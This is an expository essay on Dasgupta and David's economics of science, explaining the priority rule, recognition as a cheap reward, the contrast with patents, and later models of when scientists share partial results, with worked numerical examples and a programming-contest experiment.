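# Recognition as a Reward for Research: Dasgupta's Argument and How Well It Explains Scientists and AI Researchers

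## Why discovery is hard to pay for, and what priority means

The economist Partha Dasgupta argues that the reward for scientific research is largely recognition, meaning the esteem, citations, prizes and named credit that peers give to whoever makes a discovery first. In his view, recognition costs little to give, but it makes researchers work hard and gives them a reason to publish what they find.

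Dasgupta taught at the University of Cambridge and has written mostly about poverty and the natural environment. He worked out the argument in the 1980s with Paul David, an economic historian at Stanford and Oxford. They started from a question that another economist, Kenneth Arrow, had asked in 1962, which was whether a free market can supply enough new knowledge. Arrow thought it could not, and his reasons explain why producing knowledge would require an unusual kind of reward.

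### Why a market underpays discoverers

Any number of people can use the same idea. Thomas Jefferson compared an idea to a candle, which can light another without growing dimmer, as David (2003) recalls in *The Economic Logic of "Open Science"*. Economists call something a public good if one person can use it without leaving less for others and it is hard to keep others from using it.

One person's use of knowledge plainly leaves no less of it for others. How far people can be kept from using it is less clear. In a 2007 book, Dasgupta calls knowledge a public good "par excellence", provided that its producer is not secretive. Barba Navaretti, Dasgupta and colleagues (1996) argue in *On Institutions That Produce and Disseminate Knowledge* that even codified knowledge (the kind that people can write down and pass on cheaply, unlike a craftsman's feel for his materials) is not a public good,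 because patents, copyright and secrecy all keep people out. This stricter view fits the argument about recognition better, because if nobody could keep a finding secret, nobody would need to reward researchers for publishing.

Suppose a new method costs £1 million to find and a thousand firms could use it. Half of them would save £8,000 each and the other half £2,000, so the method is worth £5 million in all. If every firm can copy it for free, the discoverer earns next to nothing and has no reason to spend the million. If the law lets the discoverer charge a fee, the most profitable single fee is just under £8,000, which brings in nearly £4 million. Somebody will then look for the method, but the five hundred firms that would save only £2,000 will go without it, even though letting them use it would cost nothing.

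Arrow (1962) put this in general terms in *Economic Welfare and the Allocation of Resources for Invention*. Once information exists, the best price for it is zero apart from the cost of passing it on, but at that price nobody has a reason to produce it. Property rights restore that reason, but to the extent that they succeed, people use the information too little.

Arrow also doubted that property rights would have much success. Buyers cannot tell what a piece of information is worth until they have it, and by then they have it without paying. Information also leaks. Arrow imagined someone discovering, after long tests, that a certain metal resists high heat. Everyone who uses the metal for that purpose is using the discovery, and so is an inventor whom it prompts to test chemically related metals. No patent law could make it possible to find and charge all these users.

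Research is also risky. Nobody can predict what it will yield, so cautious investors avoid it. Insurance does not help much, because a researcher insured against failure has less reason to succeed. A large company can spread the risk over many small projects, but Arrow considered this an imperfect solution. He concluded that a free-enterprise economy very probably spends too little on research, though his argument is theoretical and does not show how large the shortfall is. He mentioned non-monetary rewards only in passing, as one way to motivate company managers who do not bear the full consequences of their decisions.

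### Three ways to pay

Barba Navaretti and colleagues list three remedies.

- The government does the research itself, pays for it out of taxes and lets everyone use the results. Agricultural research stations work this way. Officials then decide both how much to spend and what to spend it on.
- The law gives discoverers property rights, such as patents and copyrights, and users pay them.
- The public subsidises researchers outside government, who give up exclusive rights to what they find. Universities come close to this, with public money for salaries and equipment and free use of most results.

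The great advantage of patents is that buyers, rather than the government, judge what a discovery is worth. The drawback is that five hundred firms go without it. In principle, the patent holder could avoid this by charging each firm according to what it gains (economists call these Lindahl prices, after the Swedish economist Erik Lindahl). In the example, some firms would pay £8,000 and others £2,000. But the patent holder would have to know how much each firm would save, and would have to bargain with each one privately.

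Subsidizing research and making the results free means nobody is excluded from using them. But the funder then has to decide which researchers to pay, and how much, without sales figures to go by.

Patents also produce less openness than they seem to. A patent holder must describe the invention, which helps rivals, so inventors have reason to delay doing so. Bell Laboratories made the first transistor in December 1947 and kept it secret for about seven months while it prepared its patent applications, although two of the inventors, John Bardeen and William Brattain, wanted to publish a paper in the *Physical Review* to establish their scientific priority. Barba Navaretti and colleagues quote an estimate that about twenty-five organisations could have built a transistor once they knew it was possible.

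In the 1940s the chemist Michael Polanyi proposed abolishing patents, rewarding inventors from public funds and letting everyone use the inventions. Barba Navaretti and colleagues reject the proposal. They argue that a single institution with a single aim would favour certain kinds of research, and that keeping two institutions gives society a wider range of projects.

They call the two institutions Science and Technology. Science rewards researchers with recognition for making results public, while Technology rewards them with profit from results kept private. The two differ in whether results are made public, regardless of subject or funding, so a secret military laboratory belongs to Technology even though taxpayers fund it.

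If everyone could observe the same things and write fully detailed contracts, all three remedies would work equally well. But nobody can observe how hard a researcher is thinking, so a researcher paid for effort may not make it. Dasgupta derives the priority rule from this problem, which economists call moral hazard.

### The priority rule

The priority rule gives most or all of the recognition for a discovery to whoever makes it public first. David explains the rule by comparing research to mining. A second ton of coal is worth about as much as the first, so the second miner earns the same pay, but a second paper with the same finding adds much less than the first, though it helps show that the finding is reliable.

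The sociologist Robert Merton had described the rule in 1957, in *Priorities in Scientific Discovery*. He wanted to know why scientists, including modest ones with no money at stake, fought so bitterly over who came first. He argued that once a scientist publishes a result, anyone may use it, and the only property the scientist keeps in it is other people's recognition for discovering it.

Merton thought that science as an institution would suffer if it repeatedly gave recognition to the wrong people. Barba Navaretti and colleagues object that he left it unclear how. They argue that society does not mind who makes a discovery, but the researcher minds very much, and a reward can motivate effort only if researchers can rely on getting it. They also point out that this kind of property is odd because a researcher acquires it by giving the discovery away. The rule therefore encourages disclosure,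 which means making a result public in enough detail for others to check and use it.

In practice the winner does not take everything. Dasgupta concedes in the 2007 book that scientists gossip, so colleagues usually know who was close behind. He adds that two researchers seldom follow exactly the same path, so the loser often has something interesting to publish too.

### How the rule arose

Scholars in medieval Europe had little reason to publish. David (2001), in *From Keeping 'Nature's Secrets' to the Institutionalization of 'Open Science'*, writes that religion, politics and trade all favoured secrecy. Learned men thought it wrong to share knowledge with the common people that might give them power over material things. Craftsmen guarded their recipes, and merchants guarded their trade routes.

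Some early modern scholars used anagrams to claim discoveries while keeping them secret. In 1610 Galileo sent out a string of jumbled letters, which he later rearranged into a Latin sentence announcing that he had seen Saturn as a triple body. Robert Hooke published his law of springs as an anagram in 1676 and gave the solution two years later. An anagram helped prove that its author had come first, but it gave rivals nothing to build on. A reward for being first therefore produces disclosure only where peers refuse to count a discovery until its author has made it public.

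David traces that openness to the courts of late Renaissance princes, who supported scholars partly for their practical use, in ballistics or map-making, and partly for the prestige they brought. Princes might need to keep a useful invention secret, but an astronomer brought them prestige only if other people had heard of him. Galileo understood this, and he named the moons of Jupiter after the Medici family and urged his patron, Grand Duke Cosimo II, to send telescopes to other rulers so that they could see the moons.

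Natural philosophy was becoming mathematical, and few of the princes could follow it. A patron who chose badly might end up supporting a fraud or a heretic. Patrons therefore came to rely on the opinions of other mathematicians, who judged one another's work by exchanging letters about new techniques, setting public problems and holding contests. A scholar could earn a reputation among them only by showing them results.

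In David's account, Europe's many courts also mattered. Most scholars could not live securely on one patron's support, so they tried to make themselves known to several, while rival rulers competed for the most famous. David contrasts this with imperial China, which had the talent but only one political authority, and did not develop open science.

The explanation has the advantage of identifying people who had a motive at the time. David warns against explaining open science only by its present usefulness, as if a benevolent authority had designed it. China is weaker evidence because it differed from Europe in many ways besides the number of its courts.

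The academies came later, with the Royal Society of London beginning in 1660 and the Académie Royale des Sciences in Paris in 1666. About seventy more followed on their model by 1793. David sees them as continuing a change already under way, but they did give scholars an official place to register discoveries and bring disputes over priority.

The most famous priority dispute was over calculus. Isaac Newton worked out his version in the mid-1660s and showed parts of it to a few people. In a 1676 letter meant for Gottfried Wilhelm Leibniz, he hid a central statement of his method in an anagram. By then Leibniz had found his own version, which he published in 1684. Newton did not publish a full account until 1704. After Newton's supporters accused Leibniz of plagiarism, Leibniz appealed to the Royal Society, and in 1712 a committee of the Society ruled in Newton's favor. Newton was the Society's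 president and drafted much of the committee's report himself. Historians now think the two men discovered calculus independently.

If recognition goes to whoever makes a result public first, Leibniz should have won. The committee relied instead on old letters and manuscripts, and so rewarded Newton, who had kept most of his work to himself for decades. Half a century after its founding, the Royal Society still had not settled whether credit belonged to the first person to find a result or the first to publish it, or whether a claimant could help judge his own case.

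### The main texts

Dasgupta and David developed their argument over about twenty years, and the versions differ in emphasis.

- Dasgupta and David (1985), in *Information Disclosure and the Economics of Science and Technology*, asked whether economists could draw a valid line between scientific and technological research. They drew it at disclosure, which scientists treat as more urgent. Dasgupta and David (1987) published the paper under the same title in a book about Arrow's work, where they partly blamed his 1962 essay for economists' neglect of science.
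- Dasgupta and David (1994), in *Toward a new economics of science*, examined rewards based on reputation and sought a general framework for research and policy.
- The 1996 paper, which Dasgupta wrote with Giorgio Barba Navaretti, Karl-Göran Mäler and Domenico Siniscalco, draws heavily on the two earlier works and compares priority with patents at length.
- Chapter 5 of Dasgupta's *Economics: A Very Short Introduction* (2007) retells the argument for general readers. It also contains a warning that is less prominent in the public-goods theory: as pay in Technology rises, a taste for medals and esteem becomes a luxury that fewer researchers can afford.

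## Dasgupta's argument, step by step

Dasgupta's argument begins with a government that pays for research out of taxes and requires researchers to publish what they find. Foundations and companies also fund open research, but to keep things simple, he treats the government as the only funder. The government has to decide what to pay the researchers for.

It also has to tell good research from bad, which officials usually cannot do because the work is too technical. In *Economics*, Dasgupta describes peer review as modern societies' solution. Other researchers in the field read a paper before a journal accepts it, which makes it much harder for charlatans to publish.

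### Paying for effort nobody can see

The government could pay researchers for their time, as most employers do. But nobody can tell whether a mathematician looking out of the window is thinking about a proof or daydreaming. Research also depends on luck, so a lazy researcher who finds nothing can always claim to have been unlucky.

David notes that employers can check whether researchers turn up at the laboratory, go to scientific meetings, give lectures and supervise students. Beyond this minimum, he thinks, employers have to judge them by their results.

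The head of a laboratory may know who works hard, but Gross and Bergstrom (2023) argue in *Rationalizing risk aversion in science* that the people who can see a researcher's effort do not decide that researcher's career. University departments mostly promote researchers according to what the rest of the field thinks of their work, and the rest of the field sees their publications but not the hours they worked. Gross and Bergstrom make an exception for space exploration and high-energy physics, where huge teams have to coordinate and everyone can see who is contributing. The argument therefore fits individuals and small teams best.

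If the government instead paid every researcher the same fixed fee, researchers would have less reason to work hard, because someone who discovered nothing would earn as much as someone who discovered a great deal. Good intentions are no easier to check than effort. Barba Navaretti and colleagues think this helps explain why a scientist who fails at a very hard problem gets sympathy but not admiration.

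That leaves payment by results, which economists call a piece rate. Farmers used to pay casual workers this way at harvest time, because they could not watch everyone in the field. Piece rates became less common in farming once machines set the pace and made effort easy to check. In research the "piece" is a discovery, and a better discovery earns more.

### Why the first takes most of the reward

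Since a second discovery of the same thing adds little, a funder who pays by results has little reason to pay for it.

The funder might still want to give the losers something, to encourage more people to try. Dasgupta objects that once the winner has published, the losers can exaggerate how far they had got, and so he puts the priority rule bluntly: "Science doesn't pay runners-up." A tennis tournament can pay its runner-up because everyone saw the final, but nobody watches the whole of a scientific race. Barba Navaretti and colleagues add that a loser could copy the winner's result and claim to have reached it independently.

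He does not mean this literally. He concedes that losers get some recognition too, but thinks winners get a disproportionate share. He does not say how large that share should be, and it cannot be worked out from his argument, because it depends on how much the losers' work adds and how well their peers can verify it.

The winner's share can also be far larger than the difference the winner made. Barba Navaretti and colleagues quote the biologist Peter Medawar on James Watson and Francis Crick, who worked out the structure of DNA in 1953. Medawar thought that if they had failed, someone else would have found it, almost certainly Linus Pauling and almost certainly very soon. If he was right, Watson and Crick received most of the recognition for a discovery they brought forward by a short time.

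### Why researchers publish

The researchers' contracts already require them to publish, but a funder can hardly enforce this without knowing what they have found. Barba Navaretti and colleagues say that merely urging people to disclose their findings will not work when they can easily keep the findings to themselves and profit from them.

The priority rule gives researchers their own reason to publish, so one reward encourages both effort and disclosure. A company's bonus for a secret invention may well make an engineer work harder, but it gives the engineer no reason to make the invention public.

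Once a result is public, other researchers can check it, and people with skills or equipment that the discoverer lacks can put it to use. David also points out that because peers give the recognition, researchers have a reason to choose problems whose solutions will help other researchers. He regards this as an advantage, and it probably is for the growth of knowledge, but the problems that interest other researchers may not be the ones that matter most to taxpayers.

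The incentive to publish applies to finished discoveries. Barba Navaretti and colleagues concede that scientists are reluctant to publish partial results on the way to a larger discovery, because a rival might use them to make that discovery first.

### The base salary

If researchers earned money only for winning, they would carry all the risk. Someone could work hard for ten years and earn nothing, so few people without private wealth could afford to try. They could not easily borrow money to live on either, because a lender would face the same problem as the government. A researcher living on a loan might slack, lose the race and fail to repay.

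Researchers therefore need some income whether or not they succeed. Dasgupta takes up Arrow's remark that it is "something of a lucky accident" for the economy that teaching and research go well together. A university can check whether a lecture took place, so it can pay a salary for teaching. Success in research brings promotion, prizes and recognition in addition to that salary.

Dasgupta gives a similar explanation for tenure, the permanent appointment that many universities offer established academics. Tenure lets a scientist follow a lead without interference from people who think it is a mistake.

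Barba Navaretti and colleagues cite a standard result from economic theory about how much of a person's pay should be fixed. If a project is very risky, or the person doing it strongly dislikes risk, the best contract is close to a fixed fee. If neither is true, the person should receive almost the whole value of the output. They say that contracts in Science resemble the first kind and contracts in Technology resemble the second.

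This can be reconciled with the claim that the winner takes most of the reward if a scientist's income is fairly steady while recognition depends heavily on results. A scientist who loses a race is then disappointed but can still afford a home.

In practice the separation is incomplete, because a researcher with nothing to publish may also lose their job. Gross and Bergstrom built a mathematical model of this problem. In the model, each scientist chooses how hard to work and how risky a project to take on. Riskier projects are more likely to produce nothing publishable, but their publishable results are more valuable on average. The scientific community sees only the results and decides how to reward them, aiming to make its members as well off as possible. Its total budget depends on how much useful science they produce.

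A scientist with nothing to show may have tried something risky or may have done nothing at all. If the community treats such scientists generously, it protects those who took risks but also rewards those who did nothing. If it treats them harshly, everyone works hard, but on safe projects that are sure to yield some evidence of work. In the model, the rewards that encourage effort therefore discourage risk. Very large rewards for major discoveries would get scientists to take on risky projects again, but would leave scientists worse off, so a community that sets its own rewards does not choose such large ones.

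The model assumes that all scientists are alike and that each runs a single study. Real scientists can run a safe project alongside a risky one, which should soften the conflict. Still, the model suggests that recognition may make people work harder on less ambitious problems, a qualification Dasgupta does not stress.

### Why recognition is cheap

Nothing so far requires the reward to be recognition, since a cash prize for the first person to publish would also encourage effort and disclosure. According to Dasgupta, the advantage of recognition is that it is cheap. He calls peer esteem, medals and scrolls remarkable innovations "because they don't involve too many resources". Naming a theorem after the person who proved it, for example, costs nothing.

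This works only if researchers want such things. Dasgupta says that a good part of a scientist's education involves developing a taste for rewards other than money. Barba Navaretti and colleagues say that students pick up a love of the scientific life, a commitment to academic freedom, a craving for recognition from their peers and a disdain for money as a motive. Dasgupta writes that Science has been able to produce knowledge "on the cheap" with researchers who feel this way.

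He gives no figures for the saving. He also does not show that training creates the taste, and people who already care more about recognition than money may be the ones who become scientists. If training does create the taste, a government that wants more research can train more scientists and keep paying them modestly. If it does not, the supply of such people is limited, and the next recruits will want more money.

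Recognition also tends to lead to money. According to David, a successful scientist can expect promotion to a higher salary and better access to research funds, along with the esteem of colleagues. Dasgupta mentions the bards of medieval India, who put their names into their poems. Better poets became more famous, drew larger audiences and earned more. If scientists want recognition partly because it leads to better-paid jobs, somebody has to pay for those jobs, so recognition is cheap only to the extent that people value it for its own sake.

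### A worked example

Suppose a scientist has a 10% chance of making a discovery without much effort and a 40% chance with hard work. The hard work costs the scientist 20, meaning that a payment of 20 would just make up for the lost evenings and weekends. (The numbers are invented, and the units could be thousands of pounds.)

On a flat salary of any size, the scientist loses 20 by working hard and gains nothing. If the scientist also gets a reward for making the discovery, working hard raises the chance of earning it by 30 percentage points. Working hard is then worthwhile if 30% of the reward is more than 20, so the reward must be worth more than 20 ÷ 0.3, or about 67.

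| Reward for a discovery | Average gain without effort | Average gain with effort, minus 20 | Does the scientist work hard? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | −20 | No |
| 50 | 5 | 0 | No |
| 67 | 6.7 | 6.8 | Yes, just |
| 100 | 10 | 20 | Yes |

A base salary would add the same amount to both middle columns, so it protects the scientist without changing the decision.

If the reward is money, a prize of 67 costs the funder about 27 on average, because the scientist wins it 40% of the time. A funder who could see the effort would need to pay only 20 for it. If the reward is recognition that the scientist values at 67, the funder pays only for a medal and perhaps a dinner.

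The example assumes that scientists dislike hard work. Many enjoy research and would do it on a flat salary, so recognition adds little to their effort. It could still encourage them to disclose their results, since someone who enjoys solving problems may not want to write up the solutions for others to use.

### Ten rivals

Now suppose ten scientists are after the same discovery, and the recognition for making it first is worth 200. If one of them is sure to win and all have the same chance, each spends 20 for a one-in-ten chance of 200, which is worth 20 on average. Together they spend 200, so the race uses up the whole value of the recognition.

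If there were fewer competitors, each would make a net gain on average, which would attract others. A newcomer's chance of winning comes largely from reducing the chances of those already competing, but the newcomer has no reason to consider their loss.

The funder has still spent almost nothing, but the scientists have used time and effort that they could have put into other problems. Whether society has lost overall depends on how much the discovery is worth to everyone else and how much the extra rivals improve the chance of making it.

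Suppose the discovery is worth 1,000 to everyone else, and each scientist has a separate 40% chance of making it. A group of ten scientists will then almost always make the discovery, but so would a group of six.

| Scientists in the race | Chance that someone succeeds | Average value to society | Cost of effort | Value minus cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40% | 400 | 20 | 380 |
| 3 | 78% | 784 | 60 | 724 |
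| 6 | 95% | 953 | 120 | 833 |
| 10 | 99% | 994 | 200 | 794 |

Society does best with six scientists. The other four of the ten spend 80 between them and add only about 41 to the average value, so society loses about 39 by having them in the race. That loss is much smaller than the 200 all ten spend on effort, and society is still far better off with ten scientists than with one.

The loss is larger if the rivals all use the same method. In the extreme case they succeed or fail together, so ten scientists have the same 40% chance as one. Society then spends 200 on effort to get an average value of 400, when it could have spent 20. Barba Navaretti and colleagues cite work by Dasgupta and the economist Eric Maskin suggesting that teams in real races tend to choose projects that are more alike than would be best for society.

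Dasgupta studied races between companies some years before he wrote about science. His paper with Joseph Stiglitz, *Uncertainty, Industrial Structure, and the Speed of R&D* (1980), found that competition in research can produce more innovation than is best for society, and that companies may work too fast and take too few risks. Pankaj Tandon's *Rivalry and the Excessive Allocation of Resources to Research* argues that some duplication is worthwhile because it raises the chance of success, but that competition can lead to too much of it. Both papers are theoretical and concern companies seeking profit. Their reasoning applies to scientists to the extent that the winner takes most of the reward in science too.

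Rewarding scientists with recognition may even make the problem worse. A funder offering a cash prize could cut it from 200 to about 120, which would attract about six scientists instead of ten and save the funder money. Recognition comes from thousands of peers, none of whom decides the total, and the funder would save no money by reducing it.

### Competition from Technology

Dasgupta wants Technology to exist alongside Science so that society tries a wider range of projects. The law enforces Technology's rules through patents and contracts, while researchers enforce Science's rules by thinking less of colleagues who break them.

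The two institutions also reward different people. In Technology, the money goes to whoever turns an idea into something that sells, even if the idea is old and somebody else's. Albert Einstein got the recognition for work behind photoelectric devices, for example, while other people sold them. David quotes the physicist and historian Gerald Holton's remark that if the law required these devices to carry a label describing their origins, the label would list a paper Einstein published in 1905.

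Companies gain a great deal from this arrangement. David argues that open research shows them which lines of work to pursue and which to avoid, and that universities train the researchers companies hire. But companies also compete with universities for those researchers, which is why Dasgupta warns about rising pay in Technology.

In the earlier example, suppose the university pays 50 and recognition for a discovery is worth 100 to the scientist. A scientist who works hard can expect 50 in salary plus 40 in recognition, minus 20 for the effort, for a total of 70. The scientist will therefore turn down a company job worth 65 after subtracting the effort it requires. If the company raises its offer to 90, the scientist will leave unless the university raises the salary by at least 20, which would make the research more expensive.

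For a scientist who stays, the company's offer does not change the reason to work hard. Hard work still brings an extra 30 in recognition on average, which outweighs the 20 of effort it takes. Private rewards can more easily undermine disclosure. If a company will pay 150 for a finding only if it stays secret, and publishing would bring recognition worth 100, the scientist does better by keeping quiet. Higher private rewards can therefore draw people out of Science, or keep their results out of print, even if everyone works as hard as before.

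Recognition should therefore work best where a finding is hard to sell. A mathematician usually gives up little money by publishing a theorem, but a chemist with a new drug may give up a fortune. Barba Navaretti and colleagues similarly say that knowledge that is easy to own belongs naturally in Technology.

Dasgupta also saw the two institutions beginning to merge. Scientists were behaving more like technologists, and technologists were getting "the medals and scrolls that Science has to offer" as well as their higher pay. David describes one part of this change, in which universities patented more after the Bayh–Dole Act of 1980 allowed them to patent discoveries made with US federal money. If companies let their researchers publish, those researchers no longer have to choose between money and recognition, and universities can no longer rely on recognition to make up for lower pay.

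### Five claims to test

Dasgupta's argument contains five claims that could be true or false separately.

1. **Recognition raises effort.** Researchers work harder for it than they would for a salary alone. This would be wrong if curiosity were enough to keep them working.
2. **Recognition produces disclosure.** Researchers publish findings that they would otherwise have kept to themselves, with enough detail for others to check and use them. An announcement that only establishes who was first does not count.
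3. **Recognition is cheap.** The payer spends little on it, even after allowing for the work of judging who deserves it. The cost to the researchers who compete for it is a separate matter and may be high.
4. **Researchers accept recognition in place of money.** The best evidence would be people who turn down a better-paid job for one that lets them publish. Low pay alone proves little, because some researchers may have had no better offer.
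5. **Recognition weakens when private rewards rise.** As companies pay more for researchers or for secret results, more researchers should leave open science or stop publishing.

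## Unfinished results: do scientists who want recognition share them?

Dasgupta and David thought that scientists who want recognition have a reason to keep partial results from their rivals. A partial result might be a set of gene sequences that nobody has analysed yet, or a method that works on one kind of cell.

Scientists nevertheless publish many partial results. They may hold one another to an agreement to share, or a partial result may earn enough recognition to be worth publishing without one. The difference matters to funders because someone has to enforce an agreement, while researchers who gain by sharing need no supervision.

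### Sharing by agreement

In *Scientific Sharing, Communism, and the Social Contract* (2017), the philosopher Michael Strevens explains sharing as an agreement. "Communism" was Merton's word for the norm that scientists should share all their findings. Strevens considers research teams competing for the same discovery, such as the structure of DNA. The more they share, the sooner one team is likely to succeed, but under the priority rule only the first team gets the recognition.

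Suppose each of two teams has a 40% chance of eventually making a discovery with its own information, and a 60% chance if it also has the other team's. If both would get there, each is equally likely to be first. (The numbers are invented.) A team's chance of winning then depends on what both teams do:

| | The other team shares | The other team keeps quiet |
|---|---|---|
| This team shares | 42% | 28% |
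| This team keeps quiet | 48% | 32% |

Each team does better by keeping quiet, whatever the other does. But if both keep quiet, each has a 32% chance, compared with 42% if both share. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. Strevens argues that self-interested scientists would all be willing to sign a contract to share everything, much as Thomas Hobbes's imagined citizens accept a ruler because they are safer if everyone has to obey.

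Strevens's argument assumes that sharing helps every team about equally. In his model, exchanging information makes all the teams more likely to succeed but does not change which team would finish first if they all succeeded. A team far ahead of its rivals may lose more than it gains by sharing, and would then have a reason not to sign an agreement to share. Strevens prefers a rule of sharing everything to more detailed bargains, which would require scientists to agree on how to measure information.

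### Sharing for recognition alone

Another philosopher, Remco Heesen, argues in *Communism and the Incentive to Share in Science* (2017) that in many cases scientists need no contract to share unfinished results. In the example of the two teams, information brings no recognition until somebody makes the discovery. Heesen assumes instead that scientists can publish each step and get recognition for it.

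He gives the details in a companion paper, *The Incentive to Share in the Intermediate Results Game* (2017). Two or more scientists work on a project whose stages they have to complete in order. Some scientists are faster than others, but luck also affects how long a stage takes. A scientist who completes a stage can publish it at once and earn the recognition for that stage and any earlier unpublished ones. Everyone else then learns the result and starts on the next stage. Or the scientist can say nothing and start on the next stage alone, at the risk that a rival completes the same stage and publishes first. The project ends when somebody completes the last stage.

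Heesen looks for an equilibrium, a set of choices where no scientist could do better by changing only their own. He proves that if earlier stages earn at least as much recognition for their difficulty as later ones, the only equilibrium is for scientists to publish each stage as soon as they finish it. For example, if the first stage takes twice as long as the second on average, it has to earn at least twice the recognition.

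The proof holds for any number of scientists and stages, whether or not the scientists know about one another's unpublished results. They do not have to be perfectly rational either. Heesen shows that scientists who merely adjust their behaviour towards whatever brings them more recognition are likely to end up sharing.

A scientist who withholds a result gives up guaranteed recognition for a better chance at the next stage. This is not worth the risk if the next stage brings no more recognition for the work involved than the current one.

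### A two-stage race

The numbers in this example are invented. Scientists A and B are equally fast and are working on a problem with two equally hard stages. A finishes stage one first and has one chance to decide whether to publish it. The recognition is c₁ for stage one and c₂ for stage two.

- If A publishes, A gets c₁. Both then start on stage two, which A has an even chance of winning, so A can expect c₁ + c₂/2.
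- If A withholds, A works on stage two while B is still on stage one. Half the time A finishes first and gets everything, c₁ + c₂. The other half of the time B completes stage one and catches up.
- If B then withholds too, they race for the whole amount on even terms. A's expected total from withholding is ¾(c₁ + c₂).
- If B publishes stage one instead, B takes c₁ and A has only an even chance of c₂. A's expected total from withholding is then c₁/2 + 3c₂/4.

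If B would withhold, publishing is therefore better for A when c₁ is greater than c₂. If B would publish, c₁ only has to be greater than half of c₂. The table shows what A can expect when the two stages together are worth 100.

| Stage one | Stage two | A publishes | A withholds, and B would too | A withholds, but B would publish | A's best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 40 | 80 | 75 | 60 | Publish |
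| 40 | 60 | 70 | 75 | 65 | Depends on B |
| 20 | 80 | 60 | 75 | 70 | Withhold |

When stage one is worth 40, A publishes if A expects B to be open and withholds if A expects B to be secretive. So recognition alone can support sharing, as Heesen says, but sharing may also require a shared expectation of openness, like the one Strevens's contract would create.

Heesen's argument is stronger in this middle case, though, because a secretive B would be acting against B's own interest. By the time B finishes stage one, A already knows the result, so B cannot gain a lead by hiding it. Publishing gives B 40 for certain and an even chance of another 60, or 70 on average, while withholding gives B only an even chance of 100, or 50 on average. B might not know that A is ahead, but Heesen also analyses that version and finds the same condition for equally fast rivals. Publishing is the only equilibrium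 when c₁ is more than half of c₂. A would have reason to withhold only if A thought B was mistaken, or secretive out of habit.

### How much an early step has to earn

In *Re-incentivizing Discovery*, Banerjee, Goel and Krishnaswamy (2018) ask how to divide the rewards of a large project so that researchers share each step as soon as they complete it. They recommend breaking the project into small tasks and rewarding each in proportion to its difficulty, which also seems fair. Heesen built on an earlier version of their work.

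The proportions can be rough. In the two-stage example, stage one has to earn only a little over half as much recognition as an equally hard stage two. If stage one takes half as long as stage two, it has to earn only a little over a quarter as much, because B will soon catch up and A gains little by waiting. But if both stages earn the same recognition and the second takes half as long as the first, Heesen shows that the faster of two scientists does better by withholding the stage-one result, since they have a good chance of finishing the project before the other catches up.

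The ablest researcher generally gains most from secrecy. For tasks with a fixed order, Banerjee and colleagues find that sharing is guaranteed only if an early task's reward per unit of difficulty is at least a certain fraction of a later task's. That fraction is the ablest researcher's share of everyone's combined ability. It is one tenth when there are ten equally able researchers, and four fifths when one laboratory has four fifths of the ability. In the model, having many rivals therefore makes sharing easier to sustain, because a secret seldom gives anyone a long lead.

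Funders can also misjudge difficulty. With two equally able researchers, estimates that are wrong by up to a third in either direction do no harm.

Sharing can save a lot of time. Suppose ten equally able researchers must complete a project with twenty stages, each of which would take one of them a year on average. If they share their results after every stage, they finish in two years on average. If only the last stage earns recognition, they all keep their results secret and repeat one another's work, and the quickest takes about fourteen years.

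Banerjee and colleagues had in mind collaborations such as the Polymath project, in which mathematicians work on an open problem publicly online. A core group committed to open discussion, and others joined. In the model, a group like this can make sharing the only equilibrium if rewards are proportional and its members together have at least as much ability as any one researcher. The first Polymath results appeared under a pseudonym, but the project later began to record who had contributed what.

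Proportional rewards do not guarantee a good division of labour. When researchers can choose among several tasks, the same incentives that make them share can also make them all work on one task. Banerjee and colleagues show that this does not delay the project if a researcher who is twice as fast as another at one task is twice as fast at all of them. If researchers have different specialities, the project can take far longer than it needs to.

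These results depend on how scientists reward early steps, which neither Heesen nor Banerjee and colleagues measured. If peers reserve most of the recognition for whoever completes the work, the condition fails. Some steps earn almost no recognition by themselves, so mathematicians, for example, have a reason to keep quiet about a promising idea until they have a proof. Heesen recognises the problem and says that anyone who doubts that science rewards steps in proportion to their difficulty can read the earlier models as advice on how to encourage sharing.

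### Scientists who can stay out

In Heesen's model and in that of Banerjee and colleagues, everyone has already committed to the project. In *Why Scientists Chase Big Problems* (Bergstrom, Foster and Song, 2016), scientists choose whether to join. Joining requires time and equipment and takes them away from their ordinary research. They also differ in skill and resources.

They found that publishing partial results can then delay the solution. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a large laboratory must spend the equivalent of 60 on equipment to work on a problem that carries recognition worth 100. If only the full solution counts and the laboratory has a 70% chance of finding it first, joining is worthwhile. But suppose a smaller rival is almost sure to publish the easy first half and collect 50 for it. Only 50 is left, so the large laboratory stays out even if it is certain to win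 the rest, and the hard half is left to people less able to solve it. Other scientists may join for the easy stages and then drop out, although they would have stayed to the end if only the full solution had counted.

Bergstrom and colleagues show that this can happen, but not how often it does. The possibility is still a problem for anyone who wants to encourage sharing by giving more recognition to early steps, because that leaves less for whoever finishes.

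### A programming contest

The models of sharing also assume that scientists work equally hard whether or not they share. Boudreau and Lakhani (2015) tested this assumption in *"Open" disclosure of innovations, incentives and follow-on reuse*, using a contest on TopCoder, a website where programmers compete to solve problems. Researchers at Harvard Medical School supplied the problem, which was to write a program that quickly and accurately identifies the gene segments in many genetic sequences.

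The experimenters randomly divided 733 programmers into three groups of similar skill for a two-week contest. In one group, nobody could see anyone else's code until the end. In another, everyone in the group could see each program as soon as its author submitted it. The third group worked in secret for the first week and in the open for the second. All the groups could see everyone's scores.

Each group competed for $2,000 in prizes, and the website announced the leading entrants. In the secret group, all the money went to whoever wrote the five best programs each week. In the open group, the winning programmers got half the money, and the people whose earlier code they said they had used got the other half.

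| | Secret until the end | Secret, then open | Open throughout |
|---|---|---|---|
| People who submitted a program | 46 | 43 | 33 |
| Programs submitted | 319 | 236 | 99 |
| Different approaches tried | 27 | 25 | 19 |
| Best score (out of 100) | 71 | 83 | 100 |

Openness appears to have reduced effort. Fewer people took part in the open group than in the secret group, and they submitted about three programs each, compared with about seven. They also reported working fewer hours, an average of 10 compared with 14, though only 60% answered that question.

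Yet the open group produced the best program. Of the 33 people in that group who submitted programs, 30 looked at other people's code, opening about 34 programs each. The benefit went mostly to the leaders. The median score was slightly lower in the open group (11) than in the secret one (13).

The open group also tried fewer approaches, partly because it submitted fewer programs and partly because its programs were more concentrated on a few approaches that had all scored well. Copying what works is efficient if somebody has already found a good approach, but harmful if the best approach is one that nobody has tried.

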